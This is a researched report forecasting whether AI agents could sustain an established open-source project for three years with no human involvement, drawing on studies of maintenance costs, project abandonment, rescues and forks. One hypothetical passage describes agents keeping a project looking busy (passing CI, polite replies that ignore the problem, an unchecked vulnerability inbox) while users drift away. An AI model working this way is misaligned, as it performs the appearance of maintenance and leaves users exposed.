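# Can AI agents sustain long-lived software projects without humans? The evidence and a forecast

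## What it means to sustain a software project without people

An open-source software project consists of a program whose code anyone may read, copy and change, and the people who maintain it. Companies and governments build on thousands of these projects, many of which depend on a handful of people to fix bugs, review proposed changes and answer users' questions. AI agents, which can write and test code by themselves, have begun to do some of this work. Nobody yet knows whether they could maintain a public project for years with no person writing or reviewing code, making decisions or answering users. Most of the evidence so far covers days or months.

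### How a public project runs

A project's repository is a folder that holds its files and a record of every change to them. Programmers call each recorded change a commit. The repository is usually on a hosting site such as GitHub, where anyone can look at it.

A library is code that other programmers build into their own programs. A user of a small library for reading dates out of text might notice that it rejects 29 February and file an issue, which is a public bug report, question or request. Someone then writes a fix and offers it as a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds the library with the change and runs the project's tests. If something that worked before now fails, the change has caused a regression. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes and publish releases, reads the pull request and merges or rejects it.

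After a correction is merged, users get it only when a maintainer publishes a release, a numbered version ready to install. The date library also relies on other people's libraries, its dependencies. When one of those changes its behaviour, or someone finds a security hole in it, the date library may need work even though its own code has not changed.

Software projects tend to run short of maintainers' attention before anything else. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a maintainer of Cobra, a library for building command-line programs, writes that the number of contributions grows faster than the number of maintainers, and that each review takes longer as a project becomes more complex and more widely used. Cobra changes slowly on purpose because so many other projects depend on it. Volunteer co-maintainers help some projects, but they each pick the work that matters to them, and the rest waits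 because nobody is clearly responsible for it. A good part of a maintainer's job is declining or delaying changes, which commit counts don't measure.

### Agents, harnesses and how much people still do

An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, reading files, running commands, and acting on the results. The software around the model is its harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines this as the loop, the tools, the guardrails, and the management of context, which is the text available to the model at a given moment. A harness can also supply memory between sessions, a schedule, and helper agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also warns that developers build assumptions about a model's weaknesses into a harness, and that these become outdated as models improve. So over several years the harness needs upkeep too, and in a project without people, agents would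 have to do it.

When someone reports that agents "run" a project, the claim can cover anything from typing to full control. Three levels are worth keeping apart.

In a human-gated project, agents do the work but a person approves changes before they take effect. If a contributor submits an agent-written fix to Cobra, for example, its users don't get the fix until a maintainer reads and merges it.

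In a human-steered project, agents also merge and release, while people set goals and step in at times. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes one inside OpenAI. Three engineers, later seven, started from an empty repository in late August 2025 and built a product in which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line. After five months it had about a million lines of code, roughly 1,500 merged pull requests and hundreds of internal users. People could review changes but did not have to, and the agents often merged their own. The engineers still prioritized the work, turned user feedback into acceptance criteria, and checked the outcomes. When an agent got stuck, they worked out which tool or rule was missing and had Codex add it. For a while they also spent every Friday cleaning up poor agent-written code, until they replaced that chore with written rules and background agents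 that look for violations. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) reports a similar arrangement at StrongDM, where agents work from specifications and scenarios to write code that no person reviews.

In a human-free project, no person writes code, reviews it, makes decisions or answers users during the period in question. The nearest examples are short. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, ran thousands of agents continuously for one week on a web browser, and they made the vast majority of its commits. The agents were divided into planners, workers and judges (Fortune, 2026). *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (InfoQ, 2026) covers a project in which the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had agents build a compiler for the C programming language that could compile the Linux kernel. As the "almost" in the title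 indicates, the project was not entirely free of human intervention. Cursor never meant outsiders to use its browser, so its agents had no complaints to answer and no users to lose.

### Why finished software still needs work

Brooks, in *Plan to Throw One Away*, a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), points out that program maintenance consists of changes rather than cleaning, lubrication or repair of wear. The changes are mostly repairs to defects that were there from the start, often with new functions added. More users find more defects, and Brooks estimates that each repair has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing another. If every new defect also needs a repair with the same risk, one original defect requires between 1.25 and 2 repairs on average, not counting any work to improve the program.

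The deeper reason is that the world around a program changes. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020) summarises a 1980 paper by Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied programming at IBM in the late 1960s. Lehman sorted programs into three types by their relation to that world. An S-program, such as one that sorts a list, has a specification that completely defines what counts as correct. A P-program solves a real-world problem that its specification only approximates, so people judge it by how well it works in practice. An E-program carries out a human or social activity, such as payroll, and its use changes that activity, which creates new demands on the program. Carlini's compiler is fairly close to an S-program, since a published standard defines the C language. Most projects with a user community have no comparable standard.

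Lehman's laws of software evolution concern software embedded in the real world, which Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, call E-type. In plain words, with the dates they give:

1. Continuing change (1974): people must keep adapting the program, or it satisfies its users less and less.
2. Increasing complexity (1974): the program grows more complex as it changes, unless someone does work to prevent it.
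3. Self-regulation (1974): measures of the program and of the work on it follow regular statistical patterns.
4. Stable work rate (1980): the effective rate of activity on the program stays about the same throughout its life.
5. Conservation of familiarity (1980): developers and users must keep their grasp of the program, and growing too fast weakens it, so average growth per release stays steady.
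6. Continuing growth (1980): the program must gain functions to keep its users satisfied.
7. Declining quality (1996): quality appears to fall unless people maintain the program rigorously and adapt it to its changing surroundings.
8. Feedback (1996, first stated in 1974): development is a system of many feedback loops, and attempts to improve it fail to achieve much if they ignore this.

The evidence for Lehman's laws is weaker than the word "law" suggests. The original patterns came from about 26 releases of one IBM operating system. The 1997 paper added a financial transaction system, which grew from 977 modules to 2,699 over 21 releases, and Lehman and colleagues wrote that the new analysis supports, "or better does not contradict", the laws. The first law depends least on this data, because designers build assumptions about the world into software and the world then changes. The fourth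 and fifth look more like facts about human organisations. Agents can produce changes much faster than three engineers could by hand, and an agent can reread the code at each session. But users still have to absorb the changes, so some limit on growth would probably remain with agents.

### How large the maintenance share is

Brooks wrote that maintaining a widely used program typically costs 40% or more of the cost of *developing* it. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents maintain code, credits him with the classic estimate that maintenance takes 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost. If maintenance costs 40% as much as development, it makes up about 29% of the total (0.4/1.4). To make up 60% of the total, it would have to cost 1.5 times as much as development, and to make up 80%, 4 times as much.

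The larger numbers also have other sources from the 1970s. *Software Maintenance*, a set of university course notes, traces a forecast of over 60% to the software engineer Barry Boehm in 1976. As background to their own survey of 69 organisations, Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins (1978), in *Characteristics of application software maintenance*, mention "rough estimates" as high as 75 to 80% of programming resources. Lientz and Swanson later surveyed 487 organisations and found that staff spent about half their time on maintenance, according to DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*. In 1985 McCall, Herndon and Osborne put maintenance at 60 to 70% of each software dollar in *Software Maintenance Management*, a guide from the US National Bureau of Standards. Koskinen (2015), in *Software Maintenance Costs*, lists eight estimates from 1979 to 2000, ranging from just over 50% to more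 than 90%. Some of these are shares of total software cost, while others are shares of staff time or of a whole computing department's budget.

Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) directly challenges the 60% to 80% estimate. It combines two sets of data on IBM mainframe software and finds an average ratio of about 0.81, which makes maintenance roughly 45% of the combined cost. Most applications in the analysis have short lives and cost little to maintain. The few that last cost a great deal, and their longevity means they dominate any survey of programs in use. At a given moment, 51% of applications under maintenance have a ratio above five. The calculation assumes constant maintenance spending per year, which its author concedes is a weakness. Still, it suggests that 60% to 80% is doubtful as an average over all software, but plausible and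 perhaps low for a program that people use for many years.

The kind of work matters at least as much. According to DZone's figures for the survey of 487 organisations, fixing faults took 21.7% of maintenance effort, and adapting to changed data, hardware and system software took 23.6%. Enhancements for users took 41.8%, almost twice as much as fixing faults. Before someone acts on a user's request, someone has to decide whether it is a good idea.

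### The question to forecast

The question, then, is this:

> AI agents take over a public software project that already has real users. For three years, no person writes, reviews, decides or answers on the project's behalf. At the end, are the agents still publishing releases, fixing serious security vulnerabilities promptly and answering issues, and has the project kept most of its users?

All four conditions must hold. To meet them, agents would have to get past five bottlenecks: code upkeep, review, incoming work, trust, and standing (accounts, money and legal responsibility).

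The project must already exist, because an established project comes with expectations and a history. Some of that history is in old chat threads and the maintainers' heads, and Lopopolo found that information an agent cannot access while running is of no use to it. OpenAI's team could write everything into the repository from the first day, but agents that inherit a ten-year-old project have to rely on what its maintainers happened to write down.

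Three years is long enough for dependencies to change and for technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier) to build up. Chen and colleagues argue that a brittle fix and a clean one can pass the same tests today, and that the difference appears only when later changes build on them. After five months, Lopopolo could not say how well the structure of a system written entirely by agents would hold up over years.

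No person may act for the project, even briefly, because an hour of human help can include the decision that saves it. Outsiders may file issues, report security holes and offer patches, as they could with any public project, but agents must decide how to respond.

Each of the last four conditions rules out a different way for a project to look sustained when it isn't. The project must publish releases because users cannot install a commit. It must handle security problems promptly, meaning about as fast as comparable projects with human maintainers, because a library can work perfectly and still leave all its users open to attack. It must address the substance of issues with a fix, an explanation or a reasoned refusal, so an automatic thank-you followed by automatic closure does not count. Finally, it must keep most of its users, meaning more than half of those it had at the handover, as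 far as downloads and dependent projects can show. This condition is the hardest of the four to satisfy with activity alone, though it is a little unfair because users also leave when a whole technology goes out of fashion.

A project could fail while still looking busy. In a hypothetical case, agents tidy the code every night, add tests and update dependencies, and every CI run passes. One cleanup changes untested behaviour that thousands of programs rely on. Users file issues, get polite replies that don't address the problem, and stay on the old version or move to a copy that someone else maintains. Someone reports a serious vulnerability to an email address that no agent checks. After three years, hardly anyone installs the project, although it has more commits than ever.

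### When agents can do it, and when anyone will know

The date when agents become *able* to sustain a project is easy to confuse with the date when someone has *shown* it. Agents become able on the first day when a handover begun that day would more likely than not meet all the conditions. Someone has shown it once a real project has completed its three years and met them.

Even if agents can already sustain a project, a three-year trial starting in December 2026 couldn't prove it until December 2029, so proof is at least three years away unless a qualifying trial is already under way. It could easily take longer, because someone has to be willing to hand over a project that people depend on. A trial could fail much sooner, because one botched release or ignored vulnerability could end it in its fourth month.

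Until a trial finishes, any estimate of the first date must rely on benchmarks, human-gated and human-steered projects, and short runs. Cursor's week of continuous work, for example, is less than one percent of three years. If the harness switches to newer models as they come out, the agents that finish a trial in 2029 will be much stronger than those that started it. A success would then show that a handover in December 2026 was a good bet, but not that the models available at the time could have done the job alone.

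## What happens when a project loses its maintainers

Agents that take over an established project inherit its code, history and open issues, but usually can't ask the people who wrote it. Programmers have often been in the same position after a project's maintainers left, and researchers have counted how many of those projects continued. Because people took over those projects, the counts give only a starting estimate for agents, but they also show what tends to go wrong.

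### How often someone takes over

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave most of the code without anyone who knows it. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) computes it from repository histories. For each file, the algorithm scores developers by whether they created it and how many of its changes they made. It then finds the smallest group of developers who are the main authors of at least half the files. In a project with 100 files, the truck factor is one if Alice is the main author of 60, and two if she is the main author of 40 and Bob of another 30.

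Avelino and colleagues began with the 500 GitHub projects with the most stars (a user's public mark of interest) in each of six programming-language groups. They dropped projects with missing or short histories and those marked as unmaintained, which left 1,932. The truck factor was one in 57% of these projects and two in another 25%.

The researchers counted a developer as gone if that person's last commit came at least a year before the repository's latest commit. In 315 projects (16%), everyone in the truck-factor group had gone at some point, leaving the project orphaned. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because someone new later wrote enough of the code to join the group. One new developer was enough in 86% of the surviving projects. For example, both key developers of composer/satis had stopped by December 2015, and a third developer had become a main author by January 2017.

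Of the rescues, 64% came within a year of the loss, 23% in the second year and 10% in the third. The rescue rate among projects still waiting fell from roughly 26% in the first year to roughly 13% in the second and 6% in the third, although some projects had lost their developers too recently to be followed for three years. Agents could start work on the day the last maintainer leaves, which would remove the wait but not whatever else makes a long-abandoned project hard to revive.

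Previous contributors carried out 52% of the rescues without newcomers, and newcomers took part in the other 48%. Avelino and colleagues wrote to the rescuers and got 33 replies. 53% had stepped in because they used the software themselves. Friendly and active owners were the most common help (41%), while the main barriers were lack of time (26%), lack of access to the main repository (19%) and the need to keep old behaviour working (15%).

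Agents have the time to maintain a project, and someone could give them access, but the motive is harder to replace. A person who uses a library in their own product notices when it breaks and has a sense of which requests are silly, while an agent that only maintains the library has to learn both from tests and issues.

The 41% is probably too high as an estimate of how often projects are rescued for good. A developer counts as gone only if someone else commits at least a year later, so the 315 projects exclude any where everyone stopped at once. A project also counts as surviving once a new main author appears, even if that person later leaves.

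*Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) tracked 750 scientific projects that had seemed abandoned and then showed new commits. About 28% recovered and kept going, and 32% recovered and then faded again. Among 48 projects where a new contributor took over, 21% kept going and 58% faded. These projects aren't directly comparable with popular GitHub ones, but the result suggests that a takeover often only delays a project's decline.

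Both measures would need rethinking for agents. Malviya Thakur and colleagues count a recovery as sustained if the project has more than 100 commits after the gap and activity continues, but a team of agents could produce 100 commits in a day. They already had to exclude 14 revivals made up entirely of bot commits and 72 that stopped after five commits or fewer.

The truck factor has a similar problem, because it uses authorship as a proxy for knowledge. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that with AI code generation, authorship no longer implies knowledge, so a truck factor computed on generated code shows only who committed it. If one agent account makes every commit, the truck factor is one. But the project might be in no danger, since a new session can reread the code, or in serious danger, if the code has become too tangled for any model to follow.

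### Why popular projects fail

Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, asked developers why they had stopped maintaining their projects. From the 5,000 most-starred projects on GitHub in September 2016, they selected 618 that had gone a year without a commit or whose introductory file said they were unmaintained. They emailed 414 developers, received 118 replies, and found 36 more explanations in the projects' files. After they removed projects that the developers considered finished or meant to revive, along with a few doubtful cases, 104 failures remained. Six had more than one reason, so the counts of reasons add up to 110.

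| Reason for failure | Projects |
|---|---|
| A competitor took its place | 27 |
| Nobody needed its function any more | 20 |
| The main contributor lacked time | 18 |
| The main contributor lost interest | 18 |
| It relied on outdated technology | 14 |
| The code was too hard to maintain | 7 |
| Developers were in conflict | 3 |
| Legal problems | 2 |
| A company acquired it | 1 |

The competitor was often the company that controlled the platform (Google in seven cases and Apple in five). One developer stopped after Google released a library with the same purpose. *MALTA* (2026) cites another survey, in which developers explained why they had archived their projects. The two most common reasons were that alternatives had superseded the project and that it had evolved into a successor.

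Seventeen developers told Coelho and Valente that their projects were complete. One had built his project on such stable Unix tools that he expected it to need no updates for many years. These projects resemble Lehman's S-programs, and agents could probably maintain them by doing very little, so a trial on one of them would provide little evidence about the harder cases.

In five of the 104 failed projects, volunteers offered to become core developers, but the owners either didn't answer or didn't accept. Two projects passed to new owners, who made only minor commits. Because this sample contained only failures, Coelho and Valente also looked at 348 projects that had almost stopped, with five or fewer commits in a year. Over the following year, 182 of them (52%) failed and 35 (10%) showed signs of recovery. Fourteen of the 35 had attracted new core developers, and two had been transferred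 to new maintainers.

Anyone can copy, or fork, an abandoned project without asking its owner, and the median failed project had 400 forks. Coelho and Valente found the fork with the most stars for each project, and three quarters of these had about 13 stars or fewer. The only two that stood out were a rewritten audio player with 1,080 stars and Google's version of an Android library with 6,178. People make most forks to propose a change or keep a backup, so a high number of forks doesn't mean that many people would maintain the code. Agents could fork any of these projects in seconds, but users would still be using the original.

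Only 27% of the failed projects used continuous integration (CI), compared with 68% of the most-starred projects and 45% of a random sample. Only 16% had a guide for contributors, compared with 72% of the most-starred. Coelho and Valente warn that this is an association and that adding such a file doesn't make a project succeed. Agents could add the files in minutes, but people who build with AI often leave them out. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) examined 335 repositories that describe themselves as "vibe-coded", meaning that people prompted an AI tool for code they may not have fully understood. Only 43.6% had CI files, compared with around 90% of popular projects.

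Avelino and colleagues and Coelho and Valente both drew their samples from lists of popular projects. About half the rescuers were already users, so a project with few users has fewer potential rescuers, and its chance of rescue is probably below 41%. The table also doesn't include a lack of users as a reason for failure, because Coelho and Valente left out projects that failed before anyone noticed them. This bias matters less for a project handed over to agents than for GitHub as a whole, since the project starts with real users. It still matters for a library that thousands of programs use but few people have heard of.

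### What the Apache Incubator forecasts measure

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, takes new projects into an incubator, where mentors help them learn to govern themselves, publish releases and attract developers. Each project then either graduates or retires. Apache requires its projects to hold discussions on public mailing lists, so researchers can see the conversations as well as the code.

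In *Sustainability Forecasting for Apache Incubator Projects*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied 176 projects that graduated and 46 that retired. For every month of each project, they built a social network, which links two people when one replies to the other's email, and a technical network, which links two people when both change the same source file. The forecast uses 18 features, including the numbers of active developers, emails, commits and files, the longest interruptions, the share of work done by the busiest tenth of contributors, and the size and density of the two networks. A neural network for sequences uses these features to estimate the probability of graduation for each month.

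By the eighth month the forecasts were 93% accurate. Since 79% of the projects graduated, always guessing "graduate" would have been right 79% of the time, and the model made about a third as many errors as that. Each test set held only about 44 projects, so 93% accuracy corresponds to roughly three mistakes.

Yin and colleagues then examined which factors changed the model's forecast by approximating the model with a simple linear formula around each project. Having more active developers raised the forecast for almost every project, especially early on. A larger email network also tended to raise it, while a larger group of people committing code lowered it for some projects. The typical project that graduated had a few focused committers and many people in its discussions. Agents could easily be the committers, but the people in the discussions would mostly have to come from outside, and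 they come because they expect an answer.

In a project called Etch, senior developers left after a milestone and commits stopped for almost a year, while the forecast fell from 79% to 19%. Then one developer sent an email titled "Future of Etch". The others discussed whether to retire the project and drew up a list of goals, and Etch eventually graduated. Another project, Ariatosca, retired even though its forecast had reached 96%. All its senior contributors had become too busy with their jobs. New developers offered changes, but only a senior committer could merge them, and attempts to arrange a meeting failed. An AI agent might have saved the project, but only if it had permission to merge.

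Later work gives reason to doubt that such forecasts would carry over to agents. In *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability*, Ashok, Khan and colleagues (2026) added projects from two other foundations, Eclipse and OSGeo, and a small set from GitHub. They report F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into one number, with 100 as perfect. A model trained and tested on Apache projects scored 95.6. The same type of model scored 70.6 when trained on Apache and tested on Eclipse, and one trained on GitHub projects scored as low as 37 on Eclipse, though the GitHub set had only 21 projects. The number of people who stayed active in the discussion from one month to the next was a useful feature everywhere.

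The patterns transfer this poorly even between two foundations run by people, so they are a weak guide to a project with no people. Ashok and colleagues also delete bot accounts before building the networks, so an agent-run project would appear only as outsiders talking to one another. Counting the agents would also mislead, because fifty of them exchanging emails would look like a thriving community.

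Graduation from the Apache incubator isn't the same as survival either, because some retired projects may continue elsewhere, as *Open Source Software Sustainability* (Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2022) notes. Justin Mclean, who oversees the incubator, says in the Apache Software Foundation's *Research into Past Apache Incubator Projects Reveals Patterns for Success* that retirement can mean a project didn't suit Apache's way of working.

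### Survival as a monthly risk

To compare short runs with a three-year goal, we can use the hazard, which is the chance that a project still alive at the start of a month dies during it. If the hazard h is the same every month, the chance of lasting 36 months is (1 − h)³⁶. A 50% chance of lasting that long requires a hazard of 1 − 0.5^(1/36), or about 1.9% a month. A 90% chance requires 1 − 0.9^(1/36), or about 0.3% a month.

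| Monthly hazard | Lasts 5 months | Lasts 12 months | Lasts 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 89% | 70% |
| 1.9% | 91% | 79% | 50% |
| 5% | 77% | 54% | 16% |

The five-month column shows why a short run is weak evidence that a project will last. OpenAI's project written entirely by Codex had run for five months when Lopopolo described it. A project with a 5% monthly hazard would probably be dead within three years, yet it has about a three in four chance of surviving the first five months.

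Small hazards from different causes roughly add up. If each of the five bottlenecks, from code upkeep to standing, had an independent 0.4% chance per month of ending the project, the combined risk would be about 2% a month, and the project would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting three years. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, each risk would have to stay near 0.06% a month.

Running many projects at once could provide evidence sooner than running one. If 13 agent-run projects each ran for a year, they would accumulate 156 project-months. If the true monthly hazard were 1.9%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that time. Ruling out a monthly hazard of 0.3% in the same way would take about 1,020 project-months without a failure, or 85 projects for a year.

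This shortcut works only if the hazard stays constant, and it may not. Avelino and colleagues found that, among projects that lost their key developers, 59% first did so within the first two years of development, which suggests that the risk for projects maintained by people is highest early. For projects maintained by agents, the risk could rise with age if technical debt builds up faster than the agents clear it.

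Researchers usually plot survival as a curve that starts at 100% and drops each time a project dies. Some projects are still alive when the data ends, so the standard method, called Kaplan–Meier, counts each project only for as long as it was observed. Suppose one of ten projects dies in month 6, leaving 90%. Two others are healthy but only a year old, so nothing is known about them after month 12. When one of the remaining seven dies in month 20, the curve drops to 90% × 6/7, or about 77%. Counting the two young projects as three-year survivors would overstate survival, and excluding them entirely would discard a year of evidence about each.

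*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) applies this method to 27 repositories of tools for testing machine-learning models. It counts a repository as inactive after 180 days without a commit. By January 2026, 22 were inactive and five were still active. The curve is only a rough guide because the sample is small, and researchers in this field often publish a tool and then move to other work.

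*Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (2026) gives yearly hazards for open-source communities, based on GitHub activity up to 2021. The hazard was between 0 and 5% a year for communities that began before 2010 and peaked at about 19% for those that began in 2018, a group of only 25. At those rates, a community from before 2010 would have at least an 86% chance of lasting three years, and one from 2018 would have a little over a 50% chance. The two monthly hazards worked out above, 0.3% and 1.9%, are therefore close to the range observed in human communities.

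All these numbers depend on how long a project must be inactive before it counts as abandoned. Malviya Thakur and colleagues varied only this cutoff for 18,030 scientific projects, and found that all of them counted as abandoned at one month but only 8,010 did at 36 months. Developers also come back. *Myth* (2024), a paper about the loss of core developers, cites a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break, and those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. Agents raise the opposite problem, because a scheduled job can keep committing long after a project has stopped being useful to anyone.

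### Which causes of failure apply to agents

Agents don't get bored, change jobs or run short of free time, and a single team of agents is unlikely to split up over a quarrel. Lack of time, loss of interest and conflict account for 39 of the 110 reasons that Coelho and Valente recorded, or 35%. Another 21 were outdated technology and code that was too hard to maintain. Agents might fix these problems by rewriting the code, or make them worse. The remaining 50 were competitors, obsolescence, legal problems and acquisition, which don't depend on who writes the code.

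A rough hazard calculation shows how much this could help, if a project's risks divide in the same proportions as those reasons. A project with a 50% chance of lasting three years under human maintainers would have a 64% chance if agents eliminated the 39 human reasons, and a 73% chance if they also solved the 21 technical ones. To reach 90%, they would have to remove about 85% of the original risk, including most of the risk from competition and obsolescence.

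These figures leave out any new risks that agents bring, such as a bad release that no person catches, or a sponsor who, like a maintainer, loses interest and stops paying for the models. One reason in the table can also cause another. A maintainer may lose interest because a competitor has appeared and users are leaving, in which case replacing the maintainer with an agent would only keep the project going for longer with fewer users.

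Competition could also get tougher, because agents that make a project easier to maintain also make a rival easier to write. Google and Apple displaced popular projects even when people wrote all the code. Agents could respond by adding features, narrowing the project to something the rival does badly, or helping users move to the rival and closing the project. The last option would fail the three-year test, though it may sometimes be best for users.

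## Which forks survive, and what they needed

A hard fork is a copy of a project that people develop separately from the original, often under a new name. It starts with all of the original's code but none of its users, accounts or reputation. Agents can already copy and change large amounts of code, so the history of hard forks helps show what else a project needs.

In the three-year question, the agents would start from a somewhat easier position, because they would take over the project itself, with its name and users. They would have to fork only if the owner had vanished or wouldn't share access, as happened to some of the rescuers in the survey by Avelino and colleagues.

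### How often forks last

Robles and González-Barahona (2012) made the first broad count of forks in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*. A web search for "software fork" returned about 45 million results, so they searched the English Wikipedia instead, checked 1,500 pages by hand and found 235 candidates. They counted 220 of these as forks because each had a new name, a copy of the code, its own website and other infrastructure, and a separate group of developers. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, didn't qualify because the developers of Ethereal had only renamed their program after trademark problems.

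Robles and González-Barahona found a reason for 198 of the forks. In 60 cases developers wanted a technical change, typically a feature that the original's maintainers wouldn't accept. Another 44 forks continued a project that had stopped or seemed likely to. In 29 the developers wanted a project more open to its community, 24 had legal causes such as a disputed licence, 20 served a company's commercial strategy, 16 followed a falling-out among developers, and 5 were experiments. Some forks could fit more than one category. For example, some users of Pidgin, a chat program, forked it because its developers refused to let people resize the text box by hand. The researchers classed this as technical, though they noted that the disagreement was about more than the text box.

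They then checked which projects were still active, counting a project as discontinued if it had shown no activity since mid-2010, about a year before the check. The outcomes in their table add up to 218 forks rather than 220. The right-hand column below leaves out the 44 forks that continued a failing or dead project.

| Outcome | All forks (218) | Forks of projects that weren't failing (174) |
|---|---|---|
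| Both still active | 95 (44%) | 95 (55%) |
| Only the fork still active | 65 (30%) | 21 (12%) |
| Only the original still active | 30 (14%) | 30 (17%) |
| Neither still active | 19 (9%) | 19 (11%) |
| Fork merged back into the original | 7 (3%) | 7 (4%) |
| Other | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

About two thirds of the forks in the right-hand column were still going, more than people in free software had expected. David Wheeler, who had proposed most of these outcome categories, thought forks usually fail because they are easy to announce but hard to continue.

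However, Wikipedia overstates how often forks survive. By these counts, all 44 forks of failing or dead projects survived, whereas only 41% of the orphaned projects that Avelino and colleagues studied found a rescuer. This is probably because a revival gets into an encyclopedia only after it has worked.

Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, studied forks on GitHub, where fame matters less. GitHub listed 47 million forks in June 2019, most of them untouched copies. The researchers wrote a program to find copies with at least one sign of independence: the words "fork of" in the description, three or more pull requests from outsiders, 100 or more commits of their own, more than a year of development, or a changed name. The program then removed copies with fewer than three stars, copies that had sent much of their work back to the original, and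 several other kinds of false positives. This left 15,306 hard forks, about one in every 3,000 forks. Of the 300 that the researchers checked by hand, 14 looked like mistakes.

Of these, 14,254 had copied an active project. The fork outlasted the original in 51% of cases and failed to outlast it in 44%, and in only 5% were both still active. Outlasting the original is a low bar, because a fork can do it by being the second of the two to stop. (Zhou and colleagues also cite the 2012 figures, but swap the 30% and the 14%, which makes the Wikipedia forks look more fragile than they were.)

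The other 1,052 forks tried to revive a project that had already gone quiet, which is close to what agents would do with an abandoned one. Of these, 632 (60%) stayed active for more than two quarters. If 40% of revivals fail within about six months, the average monthly hazard is 1 − 0.6^(1/6), or roughly 8%. That is more than four times the 1.9% that would give an even chance of lasting three years. The hazard probably falls for forks that get through the first months, and some of the other 420 may have been too new to have reached two quarters. But the 8% could also be too low, because a program that selects forks by a year of work or 100 commits will miss many that failed in their first weeks.

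### How little forks and originals share

A fork could keep taking bug fixes from the original, which would make it much less work to maintain. Businge, Openja and colleagues (2022), in *Reuse and maintenance practices among divergent forks in three software ecosystems*, tested how often this happens. They looked for pairs in which developers had published both the original and the fork as separate products, since such forks are evidently meant to stand alone. They found 54 pairs of Android apps on Google Play, 590 pairs of .NET libraries on NuGet and 10,357 pairs of JavaScript libraries on npm. (NuGet and npm are registries from which programmers install libraries.) They then compared commits by author, date and content to also detect code that developers had moved without a pull request.

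Most pairs had exchanged no code. When they had, it was most often because the fork merged new commits from the original, which happened in 33% of the Android pairs, 18% of the .NET pairs and 11% of the JavaScript pairs. These figures assume that the commits went from the original to the fork, since the record doesn't show the direction. Originals had merged ordinary pull requests from their forks in one of the 54 Android pairs, 11% of the .NET pairs and 7% of the JavaScript pairs. Similarly, in the data from Zhou and colleagues, 2,477 of the 14,254 forks of active projects (17%) had ever exchanged code with the original.

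To find out why, Businge, Zerouali and colleagues wrote to 762 maintainers of forks that were running alongside an active original, and 105 replied (*Variant Forks*, 2022). In 79% of these forks, no active maintainer also worked on the original, and in 52% the two groups had never discussed the direction of the project. Some forks had diverged technically and had little left to share with the original. In other cases, the fork's maintainers had offered changes that the original's maintainers ignored. Fork maintainers interviewed by Zhou and colleagues often wanted to follow the original but found it tiring. One had synchronised too often and imported half-finished features. Another had let the code drift so far that only small improvements could still be merged.

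The result is duplicated work and, at worst, unfixed bugs. The developers of Marlin, which runs 3D printers, fixed one problem two years after the developers of its fork Ultimaker had fixed it. *MOVis* (2026) presents a tool that shows the two versions side by side, so that developers can spot fixes that one version is missing. Agents should have an advantage over volunteers at this job, because the work is mostly reading a long stream of someone else's commits and deciding which ones apply.

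### Three forks with companies behind them

Company-funded forks best show what a project can lack even when it has enough programmers. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, studied three that began after a project changed its licence, the legal terms for using the code. Open-source licences allow other companies to sell the software. If one company controls a project and holds the necessary rights, it can release later versions under stricter terms, usually to stop large cloud companies from selling the software as a service. Anyone may still copy the last open version and develop it further.

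About 18 projects had gone through such a change since 2018. Foster found five lasting forks and studied the three most popular, which were forks of Elasticsearch (a search engine), Terraform (a tool for setting up cloud servers) and Redis (a database that keeps its data in memory). The table shows the number of regular contributors, meaning people with at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the others.

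| | OpenSearch | OpenTofu | Valkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, and the company that owns it | Elasticsearch (Elastic) | Terraform (HashiCorp) | Redis (Redis) |
| Start of the fork | April 2021 | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| Regular contributors to the original in the year before the licence change | 67 staff, 3 outsiders | 21 staff, 2 outsiders | 6 staff, 12 outsiders |
| Regular contributors to the original afterwards | 65 staff, 2 outsiders (one year) | 24 staff, 2 outsiders (one year) | 7 staff, 0 outsiders (six months) |
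| Regular contributors to the fork | 9 in the first year, 46 in the year to September 2024 | 31 in the first year | 29 in the first six months |
| Where they worked | Mostly Amazon | 11 organisations | 10 companies |
| Contributors to the fork who had worked on the original | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Home of the fork at the start | Amazon | Linux Foundation | Linux Foundation |

Amazon was already selling Elasticsearch as a service when Elastic changed the licence, so it needed a version it could keep selling. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the previous year later worked on Amazon's fork, OpenSearch, including a former Elastic employee who had moved to Amazon a few months before the change. In the first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the added lines and two regular contributors from outside Amazon wrote 7%. By the year to September 2024, 40 Amazon employees wrote 63%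 and six outside contributors wrote 11%, with one person at another company writing about three quarters of that 11%. Amazon then transferred the project to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software.

OpenTofu began with a public appeal to HashiCorp to restore the old licence, which more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported. When that failed, the organisers forked Terraform under the Linux Foundation. None of the fork's contributors had contributed to Terraform. Regular contributors came from only 11 organisations, far fewer than had supported the appeal, and employees of just three companies wrote about 80% of the added lines.

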